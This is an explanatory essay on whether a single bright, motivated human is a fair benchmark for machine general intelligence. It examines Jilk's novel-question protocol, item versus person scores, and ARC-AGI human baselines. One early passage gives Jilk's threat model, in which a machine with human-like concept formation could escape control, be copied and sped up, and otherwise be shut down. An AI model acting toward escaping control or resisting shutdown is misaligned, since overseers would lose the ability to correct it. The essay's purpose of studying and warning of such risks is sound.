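# Is a single motivated, bright human a valid reference point for judging machine general intelligence on novel questions?

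## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Human performance is the usual standard for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for machines whose cognitive abilities are as broad as a person's. Researchers give people and a machine the same questions and compare the results. To do this, they need a reference person, the real or imagined human whose performance the machine has to match. People differ greatly, so the choice of that person largely determines what "human level" means.

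In February 2021 David Jilk, a technology entrepreneur who had co-founded the brain-simulation research company eCortex, proposed a test made up of new questions that most people can answer. His reference point was one bright, motivated person, and he argued that a machine with similar cognitive capabilities should do as well as that person. He did not measure any such person. He assumed that the average scores of many people would stand in for that one person's score, and wrote that the assumption "should be empirically validated".

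### Why Jilk wanted a human yardstick

Jilk wanted a warning before anyone built a system that people could no longer control. In *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk (2017) had already argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines build ever more intelligent successors, cannot sustain itself unless the machines have something close to the human ability to form concepts and attach words to them. Without that ability, a machine could not use the books, diagrams and tools in which people keep their knowledge, and would have to rediscover much of science before it could build a better version of itself. It would also be bad at predicting people, so they could outwit it and shut it down. If he is right, the appearance of human-like cognition in a machine is a sign of trouble ahead, and people may have some time to act.

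The 2021 protocol is partly a sequel to that argument, because it supplies a way to look for the sign. Jilk set the threshold for concern fairly low. In his view, a machine does not need the creative powers of an Einstein to be a threat, because typical human capabilities are enough once they are in a system that its owners (or the system itself) can copy, speed up and connect to other systems. He made the same point in an interview for Lux Capital's *The Orthogonal Bet*, where he said that people "can't hide on a thumb drive" and cannot back themselves up.

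Jilk's view of testing seems to have shifted between the two papers. In 2017 he advised against relying entirely on tests of behaviour, such as the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He recommended examining the machine's internal mechanism as well, because engineers can build a system to pass such a test without giving it the underlying faculty. The 2021 protocol tests only behaviour, and its main protection against engineered success is that nobody on the machine's side knows the questions in advance.

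### How the protocol works

Anyone who wants to challenge a machine begins by writing questions. Each question is a page-sized image that can contain text, a drawing or both, and the respondent answers in text. The challenger also writes a rubric for graders to score the answers. One of Jilk's sample questions describes a locked door and asks, "How can you enter the house?" Another asks for something a person could do with a pen besides write.

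Neither has a single right answer. A spare key, an open window and a call to a locksmith would all get someone into the house, and the rubric has to cover answers its author never thought of.

The question's author then screens each question by putting it to a sample of people and giving their answers to graders, along with the question and the rubric. Jilk suggested recruiting people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, or through an online survey if the tester wants more control over who takes part. He recommended a broad population, so that the questions draw on knowledge that nearly everyone picks up. A question passes screening, and is called viable, if most people in a stated population answer it correctly and graders score it consistently. Jilk proposed an average human score of 75 to 90 percent, with a minimum of 50 percent. He excluded harder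 questions because question authors determined to defeat a machine would otherwise use obscure facts.

The questions must also stay undisclosed. A novel question here is one that neither the test-taker nor the machine's designer has seen before. Jilk's published samples therefore do not qualify, as he recognised. He expected them to end up in practice sets, which help developers but do not count towards the evaluation. Developers also may not train the machine further for the test, although a question can include new material for the respondent to learn and then use.

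To run the test, the tester connects the machine to software that imitates the application people used to answer the questions. This lets an outside party test a system without showing its developers the questions. To guard against bias, graders mark human and machine answers together without knowing which is which. Unlike in the Turing Test, the machine is not meant to fool the graders.

Because one good result settles little, Jilk provided for repeated challenges by different authors. A sceptic who distrusts a machine's high score can write a new set of questions, which must pass the same screening, and the results update a Bayesian estimate of confidence in the machine. This design is attractive because it requires the sceptic to name something that ordinary people can do and the machine cannot. Otherwise, he might keep raising his definition of real cognition.

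### Two claims in one passage

Screening produces an average human score for each question, but not one person's score on the whole set, because the procedure doesn't require anyone to answer every question, as the machine does. To fill this gap, Jilk assumed that the average scores were a proxy for the performance of a "single motivated and bright" person, and asked his readers whether they would themselves "score at least 75% on such a test". He evidently expected them to say yes, and reasoned that a non-human system with similar cognitive capabilities should then do as well.

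Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Every question in the set is viable and novel.
2. The average human scores on these questions stand in for what one motivated, bright person would score on the whole set (the proxy assumption).
3. A non-human system with cognitive capabilities similar to a human's should do as well as a human on viable, novel questions (the matching argument).
4. So a system with such capabilities should score about as high as the human average.
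5. A system that scores much lower lacks something that people have.

Jilk used the last step to answer a hypothetical developer who says that a system has human-level cognition even though it does badly on the test. He would reply that people consistently do well on the test, so the system must be missing something.

The proxy assumption and the matching argument need different kinds of support. The proxy assumption is only about people, so anyone could check it by giving bright, motivated individuals a complete set of questions and comparing their results with the averages. The matching argument is about what follows from having certain capabilities, and human scores cannot establish that.

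Either can also fail while the other holds. Suppose that the human average on a set is 80 percent, that a bright and motivated person would in fact score 95, and that a machine scores 82. Judged by the proxy, the machine has caught up with the reference person. In truth it is 13 points behind. The matching argument survives this error intact, since it was always about doing as well as the person, whatever the person's score turns out to be. Now suppose that the proxy is exact, but that the machine reasons as well as any human and has never learned what a locksmith is. It may miss the question about the door for want of knowledge, and then its low score does not show the weakness in reasoning that a tester might read into it. (Jilk thought that a capable system would acquire such knowledge by reading.)

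Jilk reported no data to support the proxy assumption. He described no trial set, no sample of respondents, and no individual who took a whole test. He relied instead on his question to the reader, which is weak support because people's guesses about how they would do on an unseen test are not measurements. Readers of technical papers on machine cognition are also likely to be bright and motivated, which makes them a poor sample of the general public, whose answers produce the averages. To his credit, Jilk said the assumption needed checking.

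Jilk is also not consistent about who the reference person is. He wrote of the typical human's capabilities when he explained the danger and again in his conclusion, but of a bright and motivated human when he justified the test. The two may score differently. Read charitably, "motivated" corrects for the conditions of screening, because paid online respondents hurry and lose interest, so their average may understate what an ordinary person could do with some effort. This doesn't explain "bright". And if typical capabilities are already dangerous, as Jilk held, a test that requires a machine to match a bright person could give its warning late.

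### Scores of questions and scores of people

The proxy assumption links two quantities that are easy to confuse because testers compute both from the same answers. The item success rate is the share of people who answer a given question correctly. Test theorists call it the difficulty index, even though a higher value means an easier question. In the example from *Controlling item difficulty for automatic vocabulary question generation*, eight correct answers from ten test-takers give an index of 0.8. When graders mark answers only right or wrong, the item success rate equals Jilk's average human score on a question.

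The person score, which is the figure students care about, is the share of a whole set of questions that one individual answers correctly. Tavakol and O'Brien (2022), in *Psychometrics for physicians*, give the example of a student who scores 85 out of 100 on an exam where the average is 80. Jilk's screening produces item success rates, but his reference person has a person score.

Suppose that 100 people answer the question about the door and the question about the pen, and that 80 get each one right. Both questions have an item success rate of 80 percent, which is inside Jilk's range. The person scores depend on how many of the 20 people who miss one question also miss the other. If success on one question is unrelated to success on the other, about 4 people miss both (a fifth of a fifth), 32 miss exactly one, and 64 get both right. If people who miss one question are more likely to miss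 the other, 12 might miss both, in which case 16 miss exactly one and 72 get both right. The item success rates are still 80 percent, but more people have perfect scores and three times as many have zero.

| Number of people who | Misses unrelated | Misses tend to coincide |
|---|---|---|
| get both questions right | 64 | 72 |
| get exactly one right | 32 | 16 |
| get neither right | 4 | 12 |
| *Item success rate, each question* | *80%* | *80%* |

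Real mental tests look more like the right-hand column. People who do well on one tend to do well on the others, even when the tests call on quite different abilities. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* counts this pattern among the best-established and most replicated findings in psychology. The general factor, usually written *g*, is the statistical dimension that captures this tendency. Researchers extract it by factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions behind many correlated scores. It typically explains more of the variation among tests than any other factor, according to the review in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts its usual share at 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests.

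On the most common interpretation, the general factor is a real mental attribute that causes people to do well or badly across the board. On a rival view, it is a consequence of test performance, a summary in the way that a price index summarises prices. Jilk's proxy assumption doesn't depend on which is right, because "bright" most naturally means high on the general factor under either interpretation. It does depend on how strongly the factor governs success on questions that most people get right. The figure of 40 to 60 percent may not apply to those questions, because it comes from intelligence tests, which are designed to spread people out. Viable questions are easy by design and leave less room for anyone to stand out.

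### Other ways to put a human figure beside a machine's

A human baseline is the human result that a benchmark reports beside machine results. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends giving a large sample of adults the same unpublished tasks as the machine, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Researchers would calculate each person's overall score in each of ten areas of cognition, then report the percentage of people the machine outperforms. The proposal has much in common with Jilk's scheme, including the unpublished tasks, but it compares the machine with the scores of actual individuals. This removes the need for a proxy assumption but requires far more answers from each participant.

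Other benchmarks report a panel score, which counts a question as solved by humans if at least one or two members of a group solved it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one example, ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. The set includes only puzzles that at least two members of the public solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one. The human panel therefore scores 100 percent by construction, which shows that every puzzle can be solved by some people but not that any one person could solve them all.

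A panel score can be much higher than the average person's score. On the 200 analogy puzzles of *ARCANA* (2026), the panel score, again with a threshold of two people, was 96 percent, while the average human score was about 69 percent. (Neither figure counts typing errors as mistakes.) One puzzle required Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and only one of six participants knew the law and solved it. A panel with a threshold of one would have counted that puzzle as solved, whereas Jilk's screening would have excluded it, because a success rate of one in six is far below his minimum for an item. His averages are therefore a more cautious proxy for one person than a panel score is, but it remains an open question whether they are cautious enough, or too cautious for a bright person.

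On the machine side, a comparison also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model the task, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) also includes deciding when an attempt ends in its definition. Jilk's imitation of the human test application is a simple harness. More elaborate ones can raise a model's score, and Burnell and colleagues compare treating that gain as greater intelligence to concluding that a person has become more intelligent when handed a calculator. They would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A claim that a machine has matched a person is therefore about a model in a particular harness, and it must also state which tools the person could use.

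Even with the tools equalised, the same score might mean different things in a person and a machine. Measurement invariance is the property of a test that the same score means the same level of ability in two different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard formal condition:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test answers, $\xi$ is the underlying trait, $y$ is a particular level of it, $g$ is the group and $F$ is the distribution of answers. The condition means that, among test-takers with equal ability, knowing someone's group should not change the answers one expects. Sühr and colleagues object to reading machine scores on human tests as measures of human traits unless someone has first checked this condition. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may well show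 a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Jilk did not include such a check. He confined the protocol to comparing performance, avoided the word "intelligence" for what it measures, and left the interpretation of results to others. That is defensible if the goal is only to compare scores. A warning system needs more, because a machine's score of 85 percent is alarming only if it indicates the broad, flexible capability that the same score would indicate in a person.

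## If most people can answer each question, can one person answer most of them?

If most people can answer each question, one person can, on average, answer most of them. A randomly chosen person's expected score equals the average success rate across the questions, so if 80 percent of people answer each of 100 questions correctly, that person can expect to get 80 right. This holds however ability varies among people. How far individual scores stray from 80 depends on whether the people who miss one question tend to miss the others too, which can only be determined from data.

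### The average carries over exactly

Suppose that everyone in a group attempts every question. Put the results in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question, and write 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average along a row is a person score, and the average down a column is an item success rate. Averaging the person scores must give the same figure as averaging the item success rates, because either way one divides the total number of correct answers by the number of cells. With $N$ people, $n$ questions and $X_{pi}$ for the result of person $p$ on question $i$:

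$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}X_{pi}\right)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}X_{pi}\right)$$

The equation does not include correlations between questions. In the earlier example of the door and the pen, the average person gets 1.6 of the two questions right whether or not the same people miss both. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, pointed out that the result needs no assumptions, and a chapter of *Item Response Theory* calls results of this kind "algebraic tautologies". The result also holds with partial credit, since the cells can hold any numbers.

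This partly vindicates the proxy assumption. Jilk (2021), in *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems*, said he wanted "the expected performance of a single typical human", without the chance results that come from testing one person directly. If "typical" means drawn at random from the population, the average item success rate equals that expected performance.

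The success rates come from a sample, so a question can look easier than it is. A question that 70 percent of the population can answer has about a four in ten chance of reaching 75 percent in a sample of 20 people. A tester who keeps the questions that reached 75 percent will therefore keep some that were easier for the sample than for the population, and the next group of people will do worse on them. Jilk's advice to test new respondents after screening removes this bias if the tester uses only the new averages. The new respondents should also sit the whole set, because people may tire over 100 questions but not over five.

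An average can also hide how poorly most people did. Suppose five people answer three questions. Two people get everything right, and the other three get one question right each, with no two getting the same one. Each question then has a success rate of 60 percent, yet three of the five people miss most of the test. Voting theorists call this pattern Anscombe's paradox, in which a majority of voters can be on the losing side of most issues even though the majority view wins on each issue.

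In *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) discuss a condition that rules this out, the Rule of Three-Fourths, and extend it to issues of unequal weight. Applied to tests, it means that if the average success rate is at least 75 percent, the people who miss more than half the questions cannot be a majority. If half the people each missed more than half the questions, their misses alone would make up more than a quarter of all answers, but an average of at least 75 percent allows at most a quarter to be misses. Jilk's preferred range of 75 to 90 percent meets the condition, but his absolute minimum of 50 percent does not.

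### The spread depends on the correlations

Suppose first that each person has an 80 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, regardless of how they do on the others. About 99 percent of people would then score between 70 and 90. The probability of a perfect score would be $0.8^{100}$, or about 2 in 10 billion, so if all of the roughly 8 billion people alive took the test, there would be fewer than two perfect scores on average.

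Now suppose that answering any of the questions depends on a single ability, and that people have either enough of it to answer them all or too little to answer any. Then 80% of people score 100 and the rest score 0. The average is still 80, although nobody scores 80.

If every question has the same success rate $p$, and the right-or-wrong results on any two questions have the same correlation $r$, the standard deviation of the person scores (roughly, their typical distance from the average) follows from a formula that Lord gives:

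$$\text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\,r\bigr]}$$

With $p=0.8$ and $n=100$, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points when $r=0$ and 40 points when $r=1$. Because of the factor $n-1$, even a weak correlation increases it substantially. At $r=0.1$, it is already about 13 points, more than three times the figure for independent questions. A longer test reduces the part of the spread due to luck, but not the part due to $r$, which reflects real differences between people.

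### A model of the middle ground

Real tests lie between these extremes, and to say anything about individuals there one needs a model of how ability produces answers. Lord used one in which each person has a single ability, normally distributed in the population, and a greater ability raises the chance of success on every question. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) presents the same model, the normal ogive, with the same assumption about ability. For the 100 questions, it works like this:

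1. Each person has an ability $\theta$, measured in standard deviations from the population average. A person of average ability has $\theta=0$.
2. A person's tendency to solve question $i$ is $T_i=\sqrt{0.2}\,\theta+\sqrt{0.8}\,e_i$, where $e_i$ is a normally distributed quirk of that person with that question (a lapse of attention, say, or a lucky memory). The quirks are independent of each other and of ability. With these weights, each tendency has a standard deviation of 1, and any two have a correlation of 0.2.
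3. The person answers correctly if the tendency exceeds $-0.84$. Eighty percent of a normal distribution lies above that point, so every question has a success rate of 80 percent.
4. For a person of known ability, the chance of success on each question is therefore

$$P(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.84+\sqrt{0.2}\,\theta}{\sqrt{0.8}}\right)=\Phi(0.94+0.5\,\theta)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

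Because a person has the same chance of answering each question correctly, $P(\theta)$ is also their expected score on the whole set. Someone of average ability can expect $\Phi(0.94)$, or about 83 percent. Someone one standard deviation above average can expect $\Phi(1.44)$, or 93 percent, and someone one below can expect $\Phi(0.44)$, or 67 percent. Since $\Phi(0.67)=0.75$, an expected score of 75 percent or more requires an ability of at least $-0.53$, which about 70 percent of people have. Luck on the particular questions moves an average person's score by about 4 points either way, but it hardly changes the share of people who reach 75 percent.

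A person of average ability scores 83, slightly above the average score of 80. This is because scores cannot go above 100, so people of high ability can't raise the average as much as people of low ability can lower it.

The correlation of 0.2 is between the underlying tendencies, which no one observes. Psychologists estimate it from answers as the tetrachoric correlation. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that this is the correlation between two normal variables that would reproduce the observed table of right and wrong answers if one cut each variable at a threshold. The right-or-wrong results are less strongly correlated, at about 0.105 in this example. A tester who looked at just two questions might not notice this, because about 66 people in 100 would get both right, compared with 64 if the questions were independent. Over 100 questions, though,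 the same correlation raises the share of people with perfect scores from 2 in 10 billion to about 6 in 1,000.

### How much the answer depends on 0.2

Lord used a correlation of 0.2 in several of his hypothetical 100-question tests, but nobody knows the right value for Jilk's questions, because nobody has given a set of them to enough people. The free reasoning test described in *The international cognitive ability resource* (Condon and Revelle, 2014) offers a rough comparison. Its questions cover number series, patterns, verbal reasoning and cube rotation. According to *Judging meaning*, a 16-question version has an internal consistency (a measure of how closely the results on different questions agree) of 0.81. That implies an average correlation of about 0.21 between right-or-wrong results, twice the figure in the example. If 80 percent of people answered each question correctly, this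 would correspond to a correlation of a little under 0.4 between tendencies.

The table shows what happens to expected scores as the correlation changes. The average across all people is 80 in every row.

| Correlation between tendencies | Average ability | One standard deviation above | One standard deviation below | People who can expect 75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100% |
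| 0.1 | 81 | 89 | 71 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 83 | 93 | 67 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 86 | 97 | 61 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80% |

The last column changes little between correlations of 0.1 and 0.4, which is reassuring because the true value for everyday questions could plausibly be anywhere in that range. The scores of able and weak people depend more on the correlation. Lord also found that high enough correlations reduce the share of people with middling scores. When half of people answer each question correctly, scores on a very long test are spread evenly at a correlation of 0.5 and cluster at the two extremes above it. He thought that real tests seldom have correlations that high.

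Some evidence supports using the model for easy questions. Lord tried it on the answers of 136 people to open-ended school mathematics problems, including a set of 11 with success rates between 71 and 90 percent, which is close to Jilk's range. The model implied 26.4 perfect scores on that set, and 26 people achieved one. Independent successes at the same rates would have produced only about 12. The agreement somewhat overstates how well the model fits, because Lord estimated the success rates and correlations from the same 136 people, and he had chosen them over three other groups whose correlations gave implausible results. Even so, the model is consistent with these results, which clearly rule out independence.

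The model also assumes that one ability accounts for all the correlations, but Jilk wanted a broad mix of questions, on which a person might be good with stories and bad with diagrams. It also assumes that nobody can guess the right answer. Jilk's open-ended questions mostly satisfy this assumption, but multiple-choice questions would need a modified version of the model.

### Would you score at least 75 percent?

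Jilk asked whether his readers would expect to score at least 75 percent on a test where at least 75 percent of people answer each question correctly. If the reader is a random member of the population and "expect" has its statistical meaning, the answer is yes, because the average score across people equals the average success rate across questions.

Most readers will think he is asking whether they would probably score at least 75, but the success rates alone can't settle that. Suppose there are 100 questions, and exactly 75 percent of people answer each one correctly. Out of 2,600 people, 2,500 could score 74 and the other 100 could score 100. If the misses were spread evenly over the questions, each question would still have a 75 percent success rate, yet 96 percent of people would score below 75.

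Real results are unlikely to look like that. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.2, about 56 percent of people can expect to score 75 or more on this hardest version of Jilk's test. A reader one standard deviation above average, in the top sixth of the population, can expect to score about 90 percent, so she can safely say yes. Jilk's intuition was sound for the bright person he had in mind, but it doesn't hold for people in general.

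The proxy assumption is part arithmetic, because the human average equals the expected score of a randomly chosen person, and part empirical, because it claims that this average is close to the score of one motivated, bright person. The model suggests that the average is too low. On questions with an 80 percent success rate, the bright person scores 93, so the proxy is 13 points too low even before allowing for extra effort. The direction of this error depends on whether people who are bright by other measures also do better on viable questions, which is a fairly safe empirical assumption. If brightness made no difference to these questions, the bright person would score 80 like everybody else.

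### Why a panel can solve what no person can

A group can solve every question in a test even if no member can solve them all, because different people can solve different questions. If five people take the same five-question test and each misses a different question, every person scores 80 percent and every question has a success rate of 80 percent. The panel score counts a question as solved when only one or two people answer it correctly, so it is 100 percent even though no individual scored above 80 percent.

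The first version of the ARC puzzles showed a similar gap between individuals and groups, on a small scale. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people tried the private set and scored 97 and 98 percent, but between them solved every puzzle. The gap was small because both were very good at the puzzles. It grows when individuals are weaker or the panel is larger. In the normal model above, a panel of ten random people would almost certainly solve all 100 questions, even if at least two members had to solve each one, whereas only about 6 people in 1,000 could solve all 100 alone.

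At least one member of a panel will usually solve even a hard question. If only 20 percent of the population can solve a question, the chance that at least one of ten people will solve it is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent. A panel's score therefore depends heavily on its size. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people tried each puzzle from the first ARC set, and 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The researchers expected that figure to rise with a thousand people per puzzle. Adding participants makes an average person's score more precise but does not tend to raise it.

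Condon and Revelle's data show how wide the gap can become. Their full pool has 60 questions, and each of their roughly 97,000 participants answered only 12 to 16 of them, so nobody has a person score on the whole pool. The averaging identity supplies the expected one all the same: the 60 item success rates average about 43 percent. Yet more than 500 people gave the right answer to even the hardest questions, which had success rates of 8 percent, so the panel score is 100. (Since the questions offered a choice of answers, some of those people were surely guessing, and a panel score counts lucky guesses as solutions.)

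Panel scores are still good evidence that a question has a findable answer and that the task is within human reach. *H-ARC* draws roughly this conclusion, that human intelligence can in principle solve any ARC puzzle, and *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) concludes only that all the puzzles in the second version are "human-solvable". On those puzzles, 66 percent of individual attempts at a test grid succeeded. A machine that scores 90 percent is below the panel's 100, but it may well be above most of the people on the panel.

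## What do real people's scores show?

Members of the public who try new ARC puzzles under test conditions solve, on average, between about two-fifths and three-quarters of them. These averages, which cover three generations of the puzzles, are well below the figures near 100 percent that often appear beside machine scores. Although more than 2,500 people have taken part in the studies, almost all the published results are averages, and scores on a whole set are available for only two people. The results therefore show a good deal about how often people solve a given puzzle, but much less about how individuals score, which the proxy assumption depends on.

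### How the puzzles work

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle usually has two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might make loose shapes fall to the bottom, or crop the picture to whatever lies inside a frame. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid, which can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. This takes no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas about objects, shapes and counting, which children typically acquire before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one.

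This makes the puzzles novel in Jilk's sense for anyone who has not seen them. They differ from his sample questions, which depend on everyday knowledge (of locked doors, for example) and have many right answers.

### Two people who took a whole set

The best evidence about individuals still comes from the two people who scored 97 and 98 percent on the 100 private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues write that people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution could solve over 97 percent of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort. They do not say who the two testers were or how they were chosen.

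Online workers did much worse on similar puzzles. For *H-ARC*, researchers at New York University recruited 1,729 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace Jilk had suggested for screening questions. They used the two public sets of ARC-AGI-1, each with 400 puzzles. Workers had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right. They solved an average of 76.2 percent of the puzzles in the training set, which developers use to prepare their systems, and 64.2 percent in the harder evaluation set. On the first attempt alone, the averages were 59.9 and 47.8 percent.

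The two testers scored more than 30 points above the workers' average on the evaluation set, even though the testers' puzzles were, if anything, probably harder. This is the closest any ARC result comes to comparing strong individuals with an average, and it suggests that the average badly understates what a strong individual can do. But the comparison is loose, because the two groups did different puzzles and two people who agree to do 100 puzzles may be unusually keen.

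### What five puzzles per person can't reveal

*H-ARC* gave each worker five randomly chosen puzzles, except the first 241, who got ten before the researchers halved the number to reduce dropouts. Nobody therefore has a score on all 400. Five puzzles are a poor guide to that score, because someone who could solve 80 percent of the full set would have about a one in three chance of getting all five right. The study can't show how many workers would have reached 75 percent on the full set, or how the best tenth would have done.

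The scores are evidence that the misses were concentrated in certain people. If all the workers had been equally able, about 26 percent of them would have solved all five training puzzles, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 would have solved none. In fact, 40.1 percent solved every puzzle they received and 8.6 percent solved none. For the evaluation set, the same calculation gives 11 percent solving all and 0.6 percent solving none, but the actual shares were 33.8 and 16.7 percent. Differences in difficulty between puzzles can't explain this, since each worker's puzzles were drawn at random.

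Dropouts explain part of the surplus of all-or-nothing results, because a person who quits after one puzzle has solved either all or none of what they tried. But there were too few dropouts to explain all of it. The surplus is about 23 percent of participants on the training set and 39 percent on the evaluation set, while only about 11 and 26 percent failed to finish.

Results on different puzzles correlate, as they do on mental tests, but the data don't show whether the workers differed in ability or in effort. Workers received $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly selected puzzle and described the solution adequately, which gave them little reason to struggle with a hard puzzle. The researchers caution that their averages reflect how such a worker "will typically do at the given pay rate".

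### Six figures for ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the tests, recruited people for the second version itself and paid them better. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in 515 sessions of 90 minutes each, for $115 to $150 plus $5 per correct puzzle. The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, many of which the foundation later dropped. (Some puzzles have more than one test grid, and an attempt was any look at a grid that lasted longer than five seconds.)

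When ARC Prize (2025) launched the puzzles, it listed a human panel at 100 percent and a human average of 60 percent. Other averages published since then measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 62% | Successful attempts at all the test grids the foundation tried out, including those it later dropped |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test grids in the finished collection |
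| 75% | Success rate per puzzle in the finished collection, averaged over puzzles |
| 60% | Human average in the launch announcement |
| About 53% | Critics' estimate of the human average on the semi-private evaluation set |
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |

The first figure is lower than the second because the foundation removed puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. The difference between 66 and 75 percent probably comes from weighting. Counting every attempt equally gives more weight to puzzles that more people tried, whereas averaging over puzzles weights each puzzle equally.

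Critics calculated the 53 percent from the semi-private evaluation set alone, the 120 puzzles on which the foundation scores commercial models. The foundation's chart showed that about 4.8 people had solved each of these puzzles on average. Chollet and colleagues reported that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, so the success rate was at most about 53 percent. By the critics' account, the 75 percent is higher because it includes the easier public training puzzles. The launch announcement gives 60 percent for the same 120 puzzles, a discrepancy of about seven points. By either figure, a typical participant failed at least four puzzles in ten, which the 100 percent alone does not show.

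In Scientific American's interview *AI's Achilles Heel*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, gave 66 percent as the score of "the average person". Strictly, it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, so people who attempted more grids count for more in it. The average participant attempted about 33 grids, a small fraction of the total.

The participants varied considerably in both speed and accuracy, and the faster ones tended to be more accurate. But nothing they reported about themselves, including their mathematical background, programming proficiency and aptitude for puzzles, was clearly related to how well they did. A tester looking for a bright reference person therefore could not have used a questionnaire to find the people who were better at these puzzles.

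### Most players did not finish most of the games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Each has several levels and no instructions, so the player must first work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco, though the foundation's paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the number as 486. Each person had one attempt at a game, and at least ten people tried each game with published results.

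Those results cover 25 public games and 342 plays. Only 145 plays, or 42 percent, were full solves, meaning the player finished every level. Only one game had a success rate of at least 75 percent, and all ten of its players finished it. Four games were at exactly 50 percent, and 15 were below it. Counted by full solves, most of the public games fall short even of the minimum that Jilk set for a viable question. The foundation deliberately made the public games easier than the private ones, which it uses for official scores.

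Full solves are a strict measure, however, because they ignore partial credit. Only 2 of 14 players finished all nine levels of the game labelled bp35, but at least eight more finished six or more. The published table gives every result for the five games with exactly ten plays. In those games, 56 percent of plays were full solves, but players completed about 71 percent of the levels. If a rubric gave credit for each level, three of the five games, rather than one, would reach Jilk's preferred 75 percent.

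The sessions were also timed. People had 90 minutes for about nine games on average. Testers prompted them to wrap up after 20 minutes on one game and stopped them after 30. These limits can't have caused most of the failures, because half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted 5.9 minutes or less. It seems that players more often gave up. They earned $5 for each game they solved, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game for an easier one. The researchers excluded a few people who mostly did this, but the incentive applied to everyone. Jilk's motivated person would stay with a hard game, so they might well have finished more of them.

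### The median player is better than the median person

A machine's official score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes as well as on whether it succeeds. This requires a human number of actions to compare with. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the machine took and $h$ is the human baseline. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25 percent on that level. Levels it fails to complete score zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the baseline.

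The foundation originally took $h$ from the second-best player on each level. It later switched to the median player, mainly to reduce the effect of luck. On at least one level, players had to guess, and a wrong guess put the lowest number of actions out of reach. One unlucky guess could dominate the score when the baseline was the second-best player. Suppose that five people finish a level in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline is 25 and the new one is 30, so the score of a machine that takes 50 actions rises from 25 percent to 36 percent. In practice, the foundation's scoring changes, which also included a looser cap, raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

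The new baseline is still better than an ordinary person's performance. The foundation takes the median only among people who finished the level, as momom2, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. If four people in ten finish, the baseline is the finisher with the third-fewest actions, who did better than seven of the ten. The foundation also picks the median separately for each level. To score 100 percent, a single player would have to finish every level of every game, generally using no more actions than a typical finisher, and there is no sign that anyone in the study could have done that.

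The foundation has not published the average person's score under these rules. momom2 made a rough estimate of 40 to 80 percent from the foundation's charts. The top of that range looks too high, at least for the games with complete results. A player's score on a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and that share averages about 67 percent in the five games with exactly ten plays. The average score must be lower than that, because by definition about half of the people who finished a level did not match the baseline.

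### How a hard question passes a lenient screen

Both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 accept a puzzle or game if at least two people solved it. With ten people trying, this is a weak test of whether most people can do it. If only one person in five in the population can solve a question, the chance that at least two of ten will solve it is one minus the chances of no solver and of exactly one:

$$1-0.8^{10}-10\times 0.2\times 0.8^{9}\approx 0.62$$

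Such a question passes about 62 percent of the time. If the foundation had required five solvers out of ten (Jilk's minimum of 50 percent), it would have passed about 3 percent of the time.

| Share of people who can solve the question | Chance that at least 2 of 10 solve it | Chance that at least 5 of 10 solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 62% | 3% |
| 30% | 85% | 15% |
| 50% | 99% | 62% |
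| 80% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

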